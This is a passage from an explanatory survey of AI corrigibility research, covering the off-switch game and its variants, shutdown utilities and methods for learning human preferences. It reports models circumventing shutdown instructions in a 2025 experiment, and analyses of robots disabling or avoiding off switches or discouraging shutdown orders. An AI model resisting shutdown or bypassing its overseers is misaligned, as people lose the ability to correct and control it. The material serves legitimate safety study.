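Verifiable architectures, the area in 45th place, include a different way of using uncertainty. O'Brien and colleagues describe the area partly by reference to "Bayesian oracles", a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others. Bengio's 2025 plan for a "Scientist AI" develops this idea. The system would have no goals of its own. It would look for explanations of its data and answer questions with probabilities that reflect how many explanations are still open. It would be uncertain about many things but would not act on anyone's utility function, so if the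 plan works, the worry that it might understand people's wishes and pursue something else would not arise in its usual form. People's wishes would still matter when somebody used its answers, for example to block another system's action as too likely to cause harm, since somebody has to say what counts as harm. The survey's respondents disagreed about verifiable architectures more than about any other area. The variance of their ratings was 2.63 for importance and 2.97 for tractability. The largest possible variance is about 4, which occurs when half the raters choose 1 and half choose 5.

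## Why an uncertain system has reason to let people stop it

A system that maximises a fixed objective usually has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. Russell's slogan for this is "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) built a small mathematical model to see whether this reason disappears when the system is unsure of the objective. In their model it does, provided the person with the switch is rational. Much of the later research changes one of the model's assumptions at a time, and the result often no longer holds.

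### The game

The players are a person and a robot, which can stand for any AI system. The robot is considering an action that has utility $U$ for the person. She knows $U$, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. Both players want a high utility for her, which makes this an assistance game (a cooperative game in which a machine maximises a person's utility that only the person knows). The robot goes first and has three moves:

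- It can act at once and bypass the person, for instance by disabling its off switch. The payoff is $U$.
- It can switch itself off. The payoff is 0.
- It can defer, which means telling her what it plans to do and waiting. She then either lets it go ahead, for a payoff of $U$, or switches it off, for a payoff of 0.

A rational person lets the robot go ahead when $U$ is positive and switches it off when $U$ is negative, so deferring yields the larger of $U$ and 0. The robot doesn't know which of the two it will get, but it can compare averages:

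$$E[\max(U,0)]\;\ge\;\max(E[U],\,0).$$

The left side is the expected payoff of deferring, and the right side is the expected payoff of the better of the other two moves. The inequality holds because the larger of $U$ and 0 is never less than either one, so its average can't be less than the average of $U$ or less than 0. If the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, deferring is strictly better.

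Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting yields $6-8=-2$ on average, and switching off yields 0. Deferring yields 6 on average, because the person stops the robot whenever the action would do harm. Unlike the system choosing among options A, B and C, this robot can learn from the person, because her decision reveals whether $U$ is positive. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their proof is the standard proof that free information never has negative value.

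The robot therefore has reason to defer because what the person does is linked to $U$. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, waiting would yield half the average of $U$, or −1 in the example, which is worse than switching off. Whatever the average, waiting would never be better than both acting and switching off. So the same robot would protect itself from lightning but leave the switch to the person. An earlier proposal by Soares and others was to modify a system's utility function so that it would accept shutdown. At best, this made the system indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

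### People who make mistakes

Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision at rate $e$, whatever the action is worth. Deferring then yields

$$0.6\times10\,(1-e)-0.4\times20\,e=6-14e,$$

which beats switching off only while $e$ is below about 0.43. That is a generous allowance. But if the robot becomes 95 per cent sure that the action is good, acting yields 8.5 and deferring yields $9.5-10.5e$, so deferring pays only while $e$ is below about 0.095. The allowance keeps shrinking as the robot becomes more confident.

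| Probability that the action is good | Act | Defer to someone who never errs | Deferring pays if $e$ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 0.43 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 | 0.33 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 0.095 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.020 |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.002 |

At 95 per cent confidence, nearly all of the loss from human error ($9.5e$ of the $10.5e$) comes from stopping good actions rather than approving bad ones. A confident robot that bypasses people therefore does so mainly to avoid unjustified stops. A person who approves everything causes the robot no loss, but she doesn't protect anybody either.

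The table also shows that the robot gains little from deferring when it is nearly sure. At 99 per cent, the gain is 0.2 even if the person never makes a mistake, so the robot has no reason to defer if interrupting her lowers her utility by more than 0.2. The original game assumes that interruptions don't affect her utility.

Bypassing people is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool on his own. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer him a big red off switch. To cover such cases they use the Boltzmann choice model, in which the person errs less often when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about $U$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage of deferring over its best alternative is

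$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,E[\pi']-|\mu|\,P(C).$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that she lets the robot go ahead, $\pi'$ is how steeply that probability rises with $U$, and $C$ is the event that she overrules what the robot would have done on its own. The second term is the loss from her overruling the robot at random. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about $U$ multiplied by how strongly her decision responds to $U$. A robot that is certain of $U$ therefore has no reason to defer to a fallible person, and a robot has no reason to defer to someone who presses the button at random, no matter how uncertain it is.

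Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated what happens when designers make a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants. The extra uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to defer, but beyond a certain point it reduced the value the robot produced, and the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from. Value was highest when the robot's uncertainty matched the correct posterior. Russell is more optimistic about very uncertain robots in his lecture slides, *Provably Beneficial AI*. Someone who asks for coffee reveals that she values it more than the robot would otherwise have assumed. The robot can remain unsure about everything else in the house as long as it leaves those things alone. This works for fetching coffee, but many useful jobs require the robot to change its surroundings.

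### Obedience wears off

A robot that watches people will move down the table over time. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies this process with a model in which a person repeatedly orders the robot to take one of ten actions. The value of an action is a weighted sum of ten features, and only the person knows the weights. The robot uses her orders as evidence about the weights and decides each time whether to obey.

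"Should Robots be Obedient?" proves that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the person giving the orders is perfectly rational. Otherwise it does better by sometimes disobeying, because a robot that always obeys carries out all her mistaken orders. In the paper's simulations, the robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for her. The less rational the person was, the more the robot eventually gained by using its own judgement, although it took longer to learn from her.

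When a robot disobeys a person because its model of her preferences is right, she has no reason to complain, since the disobedience serves those preferences. She may have good reason if the model is wrong. When Milli and colleagues removed some of the features the person cared about from the robot's model, the robot disobeyed more than it should have and could do worse than a robot that obeyed blindly. Adding irrelevant features made the robot more obedient than the correct model would have, and it still reached the full benefit in the end. So designers who are unsure what matters to people should include too many features rather than too few.

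They also found an advantage in a cruder way of learning, maximum likelihood estimation, which picks the weights that make the orders so far most probable and ignores the prior. A robot that learns this way follows its first order if any weights, within a technical limit on their size, would make that order the best one, whereas the theoretically optimal robot, which uses a prior, may refuse. This makes it possible to test a robot's model for missing features. The robot obeys unconditionally for a trial period (ten orders in the simulation) and checks whether it would have followed each order had it come first. If it often would not have, its model probably lacks something, and it should keep obeying. In the simulation, the test helped robots with missing features and did not hold back the others.

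The trial period is a sensible precaution, but it gives up part of the original result's appeal, because designers add it as a separate rule when they don't trust the robot's calculation of expected utility.

### When the error is in the robot's own code

Carey (2017) makes the distrust explicit in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original form of the assistance game. Carey's robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what the person wants. This is ordinary utility uncertainty, but in one case out of ten a programmer has also made a sign error, and the robot believes that the −50 is +54.

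The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever anyone tells it, because it thinks the action is worth either 2 or 54, and both are more than 1. In half of the faulty cases, 5 per cent of the total, the result is −50, which contributes −2.5 to the average. Nothing in the game is worth more than 2, so the person has no strategy that makes the average positive. An off switch halfway through the risky action doesn't help. The robot values shutting down at 0 and carrying on at 2 or 54, so it carries on. It is uncertain about what the person wants, and her instructions reduce that uncertainty, but its error is in something it is certain about.

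If the designers force the robot to shut down when told, the person can order the safe action first and shutdown second. Working robots produce 1, she stops the faulty ones at 0, and the average is 0.9. This fails again if the robot can take a route on which the switch is out of reach. Carey tries rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown. If the reward is large, working robots switch themselves off too and produce nothing. If it equals the reward the robot would otherwise have expected, small incentives determine what the robot does. It leaves the switch alone if avoiding it has a slight disadvantage, but avoids it if doing so brings a small gain, for example because the switch contains useful parts.

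He also identifies a flaw in the trial period. A robot might be unable to tell a good action from a bad one, and always perform the bad one when it means to perform either. It would appear to predict the person's orders perfectly, pass the test, and then do the wrong thing forever. If the good action is shutting down, the robot would ignore every later shutdown command.

Both sides accept the theorem, which covers only robots whose prior and reward function are correct. They differ on how much designers can hope to get right. Carey would prefer shutdown to depend on one small module that engineers can verify, attached to a system with no incentive to remove it. He thinks such a system is feasible but does not construct one. His central point, which is hard to dispute, is that people need an off switch most when something else has gone wrong, and an error in the robot's values is one of the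 most likely failures. A switch that works only if the values are right is a poor safeguard against that error. It can still help with a robot's ordinary ignorance of what people want, which is the problem the off-switch game models.

### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised a related objection, which he calls the problem of fully updated deference. It applies even if the robot has no bugs. The robot defers because the person knows something it doesn't. Once it has learned everything it thinks it can learn from her, her decision no longer changes its estimate, though it may still be uncertain. If it is 95 per cent sure that the action is good and believes that nobody can tell it more, acting has an expected value of 8.5, and any chance that she will stop it lowers that value.

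A robot can have reason to disable its off switch even before it has finished learning what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that the person in their model is the robot's only source of information. If there are other sources, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs from them and then decide. In the opening example, deferring to a person who errs one time in ten yields $6-1.4=4.6$, while a robot that can disable the switch and then learn the true value of $U$ without any loss gets 6.

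Defenders can answer that this robot does nothing wrong. It learns what the person wants and does it more reliably than she could have ensured by using the switch. Harm comes only if the robot reaches a wrong conclusion about what she wants, either because its hypotheses left out the truth or because it misread the evidence. On this view, fully updated deference is another case of misspecification, and the remedy is a wider set of hypotheses.

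That set could include a catch-all hypothesis, "my model of people is wrong somewhere". Suppose the robot gives it a probability of 1 per cent. If the model is wrong, the action is worth −1000, but the person would notice and stop the robot nine times out of ten. If the model is right, the action is worth 8.5 on average, and the person would stop it needlessly one time in twenty. Acting then yields about −1.6 on average and deferring about 7.0, so a robot can be fully updated within its model and still value the switch. But if the probability of the catch-all falls below roughly 1 in 2,100, acting becomes better again. Every uneventful day is some evidence that the model is right, so a robot that updates on it may eventually drop below that threshold. Designers could forbid this, but only by adding another rule that overrides the robot's own reasoning.

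The defenders' answer is correct within its scope, but it limits what the theorem guarantees. Uncertainty about human utilities gives a system a reason to accept correction while it is still learning and the people correcting it know more than it does about what they want. Russell omits these conditions in his slides, where he writes that a robot with uncertainty about its objective won't disable its off switch and is provably beneficial.

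The robot can also learn too little from a person's behaviour. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes an "inference ceiling" for a robot that infers goals from actions. Suppose that pressing the switch is the only right action under one goal, while pressing and not pressing are equally good under another. Even a perfectly rational person might press in either case. Because a press is twice as probable under the first goal, a robot that was 50 per cent confident in that goal becomes only two-thirds confident when she presses. If it needs more confidence than that before stopping, her press is not enough. In the paper's remedy, the person chooses her actions with the robot's inference in mind, and the robot interprets them accordingly.

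### Machines that know things people don't

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, arguing that shutdown matters most for powerful systems, which may have much private information. In their main example, someone wants an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that works with only one version, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

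| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| She has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| She has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she has to decide without knowing which code it has. She should refuse if she has version 1.0, since running the code is then worth −1 on average, and agree if she has version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1 overall. The assistant can raise this to 1.75 by asking only about the code for 2.0 and running the code for 1.0 without asking, since at worst that code fails harmlessly. This is the only optimal plan. So a system that completely shares her goals will sometimes act without asking her, even though she is perfectly rational, and she benefits from this.

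Letting the assistant report which code it has would solve the problem. She would agree only when code and version match, and the average would rise to 2. In general, if either player can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make all the decisions. But Garber and colleagues show that three partial remedies can each make the machine defer less often: giving the person more information, giving the machine less, or opening a limited channel between them. More information or communication never lowers the expected payoff, and can raise it even while making the machine defer less.

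They also prove that a machine can always defer to someone who knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer to someone who knows nothing that it doesn't. The second result is another form of fully updated deference. In practice, the person can't tell from outside whether the machine bypassed her because it knew better or because it was faulty.

### What happens without uncertainty

None of these objections shows that a system would be safer without uncertainty, and work on a more careful version of the game suggests it would be less safe. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) had already recast the game in the standard form for games with incomplete information, in which Nature first draws the utility at random. Benavoli and colleagues object that this version assumes that an irrational person minimises her own utility, and that its robot never learns from her preferences.

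They use a signalling game instead, in which an informed player sends a message to an uninformed one. The person's message is a set of choices between pairs of options. The machine uses it to calculate a posterior over her utility function, and then considers replacing the status quo with a new option. It can go ahead, leave things alone or let her decide. Her decisions contain random noise, so that she often confuses options of similar value and rarely confuses very different ones. The results fall into four cases:

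| | Machine certain of her utilities | Machine uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| She never errs | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
| She sometimes errs | Deferring is never optimal | It depends on her errors and the machine's doubt |

The lower left case contains the main result. When the person can make mistakes, the machine stays under supervision only if it is uncertain. Suppose the machine is certain that the new option is worth 10 and the status quo 5, and the person picks the better one 98 per cent of the time. Deferring to her is worth 9.9, and acting without asking is worth 10. A weighted average of two different numbers is always below the larger one, so a machine that is certain will not ask, however rarely she errs. If sending messages lowers the payoff, it will not ask even someone who never errs.

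Benavoli and colleagues conclude that nobody should build such a machine around a model that outputs only point predictions, as ordinary neural networks do. They tested this in 1,000 simulations, giving the machine 30 noisy choices each time. The machine never deferred when it used a single best estimate, as the proof guarantees. Three methods of approximating the full posterior, ranging from a quick one to one that needs far more computation, led to similar decisions, and with each of them the machine deferred in some runs. A rough estimate of the uncertainty therefore seems to be enough for some deference, at least on problems of this size.

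The proof that uncertainty is necessary covers only machines that decide whether to defer by maximising estimated utility. A company can instead write a rule that its shopping agent must ask before spending more than 50 euros, and the rule works whether or not the agent represents any uncertainty. Uncertainty is also not sufficient, as the lower right case shows. The proof assumes that the machine's prior is correct and that both players know it, which Carey denies. The earlier paper with these results, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), leaves open whether designers could use what they know about human utilities to choose priors that favour deferring, and what happens when the game repeats.

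### The decision theory behind the proof

All of these models assume that the machine maximises expected utility and learns by Bayes' rule. In 2025 the philosopher Sven Neth questioned this assumption. It matters little if the person knows $U$ and never errs, because deferring is then at least as good as each alternative in every possible case, and few theories of rational choice would reject such an option.

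The theory matters more when the person is fallible. Suppose the machine can only place the probability that the action is good between 0.6 and 0.95, and the person errs one time in five. Deferring is then worth between 3.2 and 7.4, acting between −2 and 8.5, and switching off 0. The machine defers if it goes by the worst case and acts if it goes by the best case. So imprecise probabilities don't necessarily make a machine less willing to defer, but whether it defers now depends on a choice of rule that the original game didn't require.

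Benavoli and colleagues reply to several criticisms of this kind. In response to the suggestion that machines should use sets of probabilities, they argue that a machine can learn with ordinary probabilities even if it learns that a person's preferences are incomplete. They accept that the axioms of expected utility are too strict to describe people, and their method learns the utility of whole acts without separating beliefs from tastes. These replies concern the model of the person, and the machine still maximises expected utilities. They cite their simulations in response to the objection that exact Bayesian calculation is intractable. They also prove that a person in their game does best by reporting her preferences honestly, since the machine uses them only for her benefit.

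They concede more on two points. A machine might not update by Bayes' rule, or might not update at all when it receives new preferences. They call this an open problem, and it is a serious one because the argument for deferring depends on the machine treating people's choices as evidence. They also accept that their guarantees fail when the person and the machine have different beliefs about the world, as in Garber and colleagues' game, and they leave fixing this to future work.

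### Putting shutdown first

On shutdown, Benavoli and colleagues cite an experiment rather than relying on uncertainty. Schlatter and colleagues tested language models that were current in 2025, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model worked through several tasks after a warning that it would be shut down partway. Some models occasionally rewrote or circumvented the shutdown instruction to finish the tasks. Most resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than when it came from the user, even though the system prompt holds the developer's standing instructions and normally takes precedence. Uncertainty about what people wanted is a poor explanation for this resistance, since the models had been told to allow shutdown.

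In their model of the problem, each option combines a task with a decision to stay on or shut down. They want a machine that never blocks a shutdown when told to shut down, never causes one when told to stay on, and ranks tasks the same way in both cases. The last requirement means the machine's utility is a sum of two parts, one for the shutdown decision and one for the task. They prove that the first two requirements can then hold for all tasks only if the shutdown part depends on what the person has just told the machine to do. In effect, the machine gets a bonus for obeying, and the bonus has to exceed anything it could gain on the task.

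They doubt that a machine would reliably learn this from examples of people's choices. If the examples don't record what the person had commanded, the machine learns only whether she preferred shutdown more often than not, and then tries to cause shutdowns or to prevent them. So they would build the bonus in, but no finite bonus is large enough for every number of tasks. If a task is worth at most 10 and the bonus is 15, a machine with one task left obeys. With two left, it can gain up to 20 by blocking the shutdown, so it blocks. An infinite bonus makes the machine useless. Infinity plus 2 equals infinity plus 5, so the machine can no longer tell a good way of doing the task from a bad one.

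Their solution is a lexicographic utility, which ranks options first by whether they obey the shutdown command and considers the task only to break ties. The machine still does its tasks well, but no number of completed tasks can outweigh one act of disobedience. Utilities with this property are called non-Archimedean. To let the machine defer as well, they assume that people can make mistakes about the task but not about whether they want the machine to shut down.

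Strict priorities cause trouble when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues observe that a machine that gives "do not kill" strict priority might refuse to drive a car, because any drive risks a fatal accident. They consider shutdown easier because the command is clear and engineers can prepare for its consequences, as airlines do by having a pilot ready when the autopilot goes off. But whether a machine will be able to obey a future command is also uncertain. If one plan makes a failure to shut down a billionth more likely than another, a machine that applies strict priority to probabilities must reject that plan, even if it is far better in every other way.

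A bigger gap is that the model treats the person's command as fixed. Obeying an order to shut down and obeying an order to stay on score equally well on the first comparison, so task performance decides between them, and the machine will usually get more of the task done if it stays on. If it could influence which order the person gives, it would have a reason to discourage her from ordering a shutdown. Carey's robot did much the same when it avoided the place where its switch worked. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out time, and that over a longer period an agent might accept a worse result now to manipulate the button later. They also leave open how to implement a lexicographic utility in a real system.

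## Learning a utility function from choices and behaviour

The robots in the off-switch game start with a probability distribution over what a person wants. To get such a distribution from evidence, a system needs a likelihood, which requires an assumption about how often people pick the worse option. That assumption largely determines how quickly the system becomes confident.

### A posterior by hand

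Suppose a household robot considers two hypotheses equally likely. Either a person likes tea better than coffee by one unit of utility, or she likes coffee better by one unit. In the Boltzmann choice model, the probability that she picks tea is

$$P(\text{tea})=\frac{e^{\beta u(\text{tea})}}{e^{\beta u(\text{tea})}+e^{\beta u(\text{coffee})}}.$$

The scale $\beta$ measures how rational she is. At zero she picks at random, and at very high values she almost never picks the drink she likes less. With $\beta=1$, a tea lover picks tea 73 per cent of the time and a coffee lover 27 per cent. Each cup of tea therefore multiplies the odds of the tea hypothesis by 2.72, the ratio of these probabilities. After three cups in a row the odds are about 20 to 1, a probability of 95 per cent. With $\beta=0.2$ the two probabilities are 55 and 45 per cent, and after the same three cups the robot assigns the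 tea hypothesis a probability of only 65 per cent.

| $\beta$ | She picks the drink she prefers | Odds after three teas | Probability that she prefers tea | Teas in a row needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 1.8 to 1 | 65% | 15 |
| 1 | 73% | 20 to 1 | 95% | 3 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 3.3 million to 1 | over 99.9999% | 1 |

The robot can't tell which row is right from three cups of tea. It could put a prior on $\beta$ as well. If it treats 0.2 and 1 as equally likely, the answer is 83 per cent, but someone still has to choose those two values.

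More data can make the robot's inference worse if it considers too few hypotheses. Suppose it counts 60 teas and 57 coffees. With $\beta=1$, the odds are again 20 to 1 in favour of tea, because they depend only on the surplus of three. But if she liked tea as much as the robot's tea hypothesis assumes, she would have picked it about 86 times out of 117. The record is about 280,000 times more probable if she has no preference than if the tea hypothesis is true. A robot that doesn't consider this third possibility will still be 95 per cent confident that she prefers tea.

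### Inferring rewards from behaviour over time

Unlike a single choice of drink, a longer stretch of behaviour often includes things people don't enjoy but do for the sake of something later. Walking to the kitchen, for example, doesn't show that a person enjoys the walk. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to take this into account. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) assumes that the observed behaviour is optimal and works out the set of all reward functions for which it would be.

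Oh, in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives the condition that defines this set. In every state $s$, the action $a^*$ that the person takes must lead to states at least as valuable as those that any other action $a$ leads to:

$$\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a^*)\,V(s')\;\ge\;\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

$V(s')$ is the total discounted reward she collects from $s'$ onwards if she keeps behaving as observed. This total is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, so each condition is a linear inequality. Standard software can therefore search for rewards that satisfy all the conditions.

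Suppose a person can be in the study, with reward $R_S$, or the kitchen, with reward $R_K$, and at each step either stays or switches. She always goes to the kitchen and remains there. If the discount factor is 0.9, being in the kitchen is worth $10R_K$ and being in the study is worth $R_S+9R_K$. The condition for her behaviour to be optimal reduces to $R_K\ge R_S$, so her behaviour reveals only this inequality. Rewards of zero in both rooms also satisfy it.

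To pick one answer, Ng and Russell look for rewards under which each observed action beats the next best by a wide margin, and they subtract a penalty $\lambda$ for large rewards. In the two-room example, if the designer limits rewards to between −1 and 1, the kitchen gets +1 and the study −1 when $\lambda$ is below 2, and both get 0 when $\lambda$ is above 2. The person did the same thing in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the designer's choice of $\lambda$. The method returns a single reward function and doesn't record how many others would have fitted. It also assumes that the person never makes mistakes, so if she goes back to the study even once, only reward functions that value the two rooms equally still fit.

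Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace the inequality with the Boltzmann model:

$$P(a\mid s,R)=\frac{e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a;R)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a';R)}}.$$

$Q^*$ is the total discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, and $\alpha$ has the same role as $\beta$. They assume that the person is pursuing reward rather than exploring and that her habits don't change. Each observed step then counts as separate evidence, so the likelihoods multiply. In the two-room example, one hypothesis is that only the kitchen has a reward of 1, and the other is that only the study does. With $\alpha=1$, each step on which she stays in the kitchen multiplies the odds of the kitchen hypothesis by 2.46. A trip back to the study divides those odds by 2.46 but doesn't rule out either hypothesis.

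The posterior has no simple formula, so Ramachandran and Amir draw samples from it. Their program starts with a random reward function and repeatedly proposes a small change to it. If the new function is more probable than the old one, the program accepts the change. Otherwise, it accepts the change with a probability equal to the new function's probability divided by the old one's. It recomputes the optimal behaviour only when a change to the reward function has altered that behaviour. After many steps, the reward functions it visits form a sample from the posterior.

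The published version mistakenly treats the denominator above as a constant and leaves it out of the ratio, although the denominator depends on $R$. Adding 1 to the reward of both rooms changes none of the choice probabilities, but it raises every $Q^*$ by 10, which counts as a better fit if the denominator is left out. An implementation of the method therefore needs to compute the denominator.

To estimate the rewards from the posterior distribution, Ramachandran and Amir recommend using its mean or median, because it usually has several peaks and the highest one may be unrepresentative. They prove that Ng and Russell's algorithm returns that highest peak if the observed behaviour is complete and optimal, for a prior under which most rewards are probably close to zero. For choosing actions, they prove that the best policy is the one that is optimal for the mean reward, as in the choice among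 A, B and C.

In their experiments, on random environments with between 10 and 1,000 states, the Bayesian method came substantially closer to the true rewards and the best policy than Ng and Russell's did. The simulated experts were deliberately imperfect. One had stopped learning before it reached the best policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Ng and Russell's method was likely to do badly on this test because it assumes that experts make no mistakes.

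### Learning from comparisons

People can often judge what they cannot demonstrate. Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, use only statements that one item is better than another. They give each item $x$ an unknown utility $f(x)$. Their prior, a Gaussian process, treats all these utilities as one bell curve in many dimensions and assumes that similar items probably have similar utilities. Each judgement contains random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, so the probability that someone prefers $v$ to $u$ is

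$$P(v\succ u)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{f(v)-f(u)}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Plotted against the difference in utility, this is an S-shaped curve very close to the Boltzmann one. The posterior is not quite a bell curve, but its peak is easy to find, and Chu and Ghahramani fit a bell curve around it. The output is therefore an approximate distribution. For a new pair $r$ and $s$ with estimated utilities $\mu_r$ and $\mu_s$, the prediction is

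$$P(r\succ s)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_r-\mu_s}{\sqrt{2\sigma^2+v}}\right),$$

where $v$ is the remaining variance of the difference between the two utilities.

The predicted probability that a person chooses one option over another is $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2\sigma^2+v})$, where $d$ is the estimated difference in utility, $2\sigma^2$ is the variance from noise in the person's choices (aleatoric uncertainty) and $v$ is the variance of the estimate (epistemic uncertainty). More comparisons reduce $v$ but not $2\sigma^2$. If $2\sigma^2=1$, the prediction is $\Phi(0.5)$, or 69 per cent, both for a pair whose utilities are known to differ by 0.5 and for a pair with an estimated difference of 1 and $v=3$. Because the method also gives $v$, a system can tell that only the second pair is worth asking about.

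Chu and Ghahramani's model has three limitations. It fixes $\sigma$ at its most probable value, which leaves out uncertainty about how noisy the judges are. Its computing time grows with the cube of the number of items, and it assumes that a single utility function ranks everything. *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* (2022) drops this last assumption to allow for circular preferences, and *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) sets out a framework that also covers conflicting utilities and differences too small to notice.

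The reward models used to train language models normally rely on a rule that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(1\succ2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}.$$

This is the Boltzmann model with two options and $\beta=1$. Developers train a neural network to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. Setting $\beta$ to 1 doesn't worsen the fit, since the network can scale its rewards to match the data. But the unit of reward then depends on how consistent the raters are. Two options differ by one unit when 73 per cent of raters prefer the one with the higher reward.

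The standard version returns one best estimate. For a pair of answers considered alone, the best-fitting gap in reward is $\ln(7/3)\approx0.85$ whether 7 out of 10 raters prefer the first answer or 700 out of 1,000 do. The standard error is about 0.69 in the first case and 0.07 in the second, but the reward model outputs neither, and recovering that information from a large network is itself a research problem. If there were only three raters and they all agreed, the best-fitting gap would be infinite. In practice the gap stays finite because the network has to fit many similar answers at once and developers limit how far training can push it.

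### Everything as a noisy choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, argue that these methods, and many others, share one model. A person picks an option $c$ from some set $\mathcal C$. Each option stands for something the robot could do, $\psi(c)$, and she is more likely to pick options that stand for better behaviour:

$$P(c\mid r,\mathcal C)=\frac{e^{\beta r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c'\in\mathcal C}e^{\beta r(\psi(c'))}}.$$

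They also give a reason for the exponential form. If we know only that a person's choices are on average within some distance $\varepsilon$ of the best, this distribution assumes the least beyond that. A larger $\varepsilon$ corresponds to a smaller $\beta$.

To interpret a new kind of feedback, a designer has to decide what the options were and what each one stands for:

| What the person does | What she chose from | What her choice stands for |
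|---|---|---|
| Compares two runs | The two runs | The run she picked |
| Demonstrates a task | Every run she could have performed | The run she performed |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Every push she could have given | The planned path, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | Staying put from then on |
| Gives an instruction | Every instruction she might have given | A random run that complies |
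| Says "bad" | "Good" or "bad" | The run she had expected |
| Leaves a carpet untrodden | Every state she could have left the house in | A random past that ends in this state |

What we can infer from a person's choice often depends mainly on the options she had. Suppose she tells a robot "Do not go into the water". The robot could obey by standing still, but if she had wanted that, she would probably have told it to stand still. Her choice of a different instruction is therefore evidence against that reading. Inverse reward design treats even a hand-written reward function as the designer's noisy choice among reward functions.

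A robot can combine different kinds of feedback by multiplying their likelihoods, provided they are independent given the rewards. When Jeon and colleagues had a robot choose which kind to ask for next, demonstrations were the most informative at first, but comparisons were more informative once the robot had a rough estimate of what the person wanted.

The weak point is that nobody observes most of these option sets. Suppose there was no coffee in the house on the three mornings when the person drank tea. Her choices are then no evidence of her taste, and the probability that she prefers tea should stay at 50 per cent. A robot that assumes coffee was available would put it at 95 per cent. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong guess about the options leads to worse inferences, and that a robot with a wrong model of the person might infer a worse reward function than a designer would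 have written by hand.

Methods that share a likelihood can still produce different kinds of output. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning keeps the whole posterior, and the Gaussian process method keeps an approximation to it. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a popular method from 2008, applies the Boltzmann model to entire runs but returns only the best-fitting reward. Neural reward models also return only the best-fitting reward. Many comparison methods treat choices as error-free, which amounts to an infinite $\beta$, and then select one reward function that satisfies all of them. These methods keep only one reward function mainly because summing over all possible reward functions is usually infeasible.

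### When the person knows the robot is learning

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out two problems with this approach. First, a robot that adopts the reward function it infers from watching someone get coffee will try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by making the robot's goal the person's reward. Second, watching someone act efficiently is often a poor way to learn. Someone who wants a robot to learn to make coffee would explain the steps and show it where the spare beans are, and the robot would ask what the steam button does.

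Their assistance game has these parts:

- a set of world states, and a set of actions for each of the two players;
- a rule giving the probability of the next state, given the current state and both actions;
- a set $\Theta$ of possible reward parameters, and a reward $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$ that both players receive;
- a prior over the starting state and $\theta$, and a discount factor.

Only the person observes $\theta$, but both the person and the robot see the state and each other's actions. Because they share the reward, the person has a reason to teach and the robot to learn, even though the definition requires neither.

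In their example, a person values each paperclip at $\theta$ and each staple at $1-\theta$, and a robot initially considers every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta=0.49$, so she slightly prefers staples. If she considered only the value of her own two items, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that $\theta$ is below a half and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her items are worth only 1, but the robot concludes that she values both kinds about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her. She loses 0.02 on her own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

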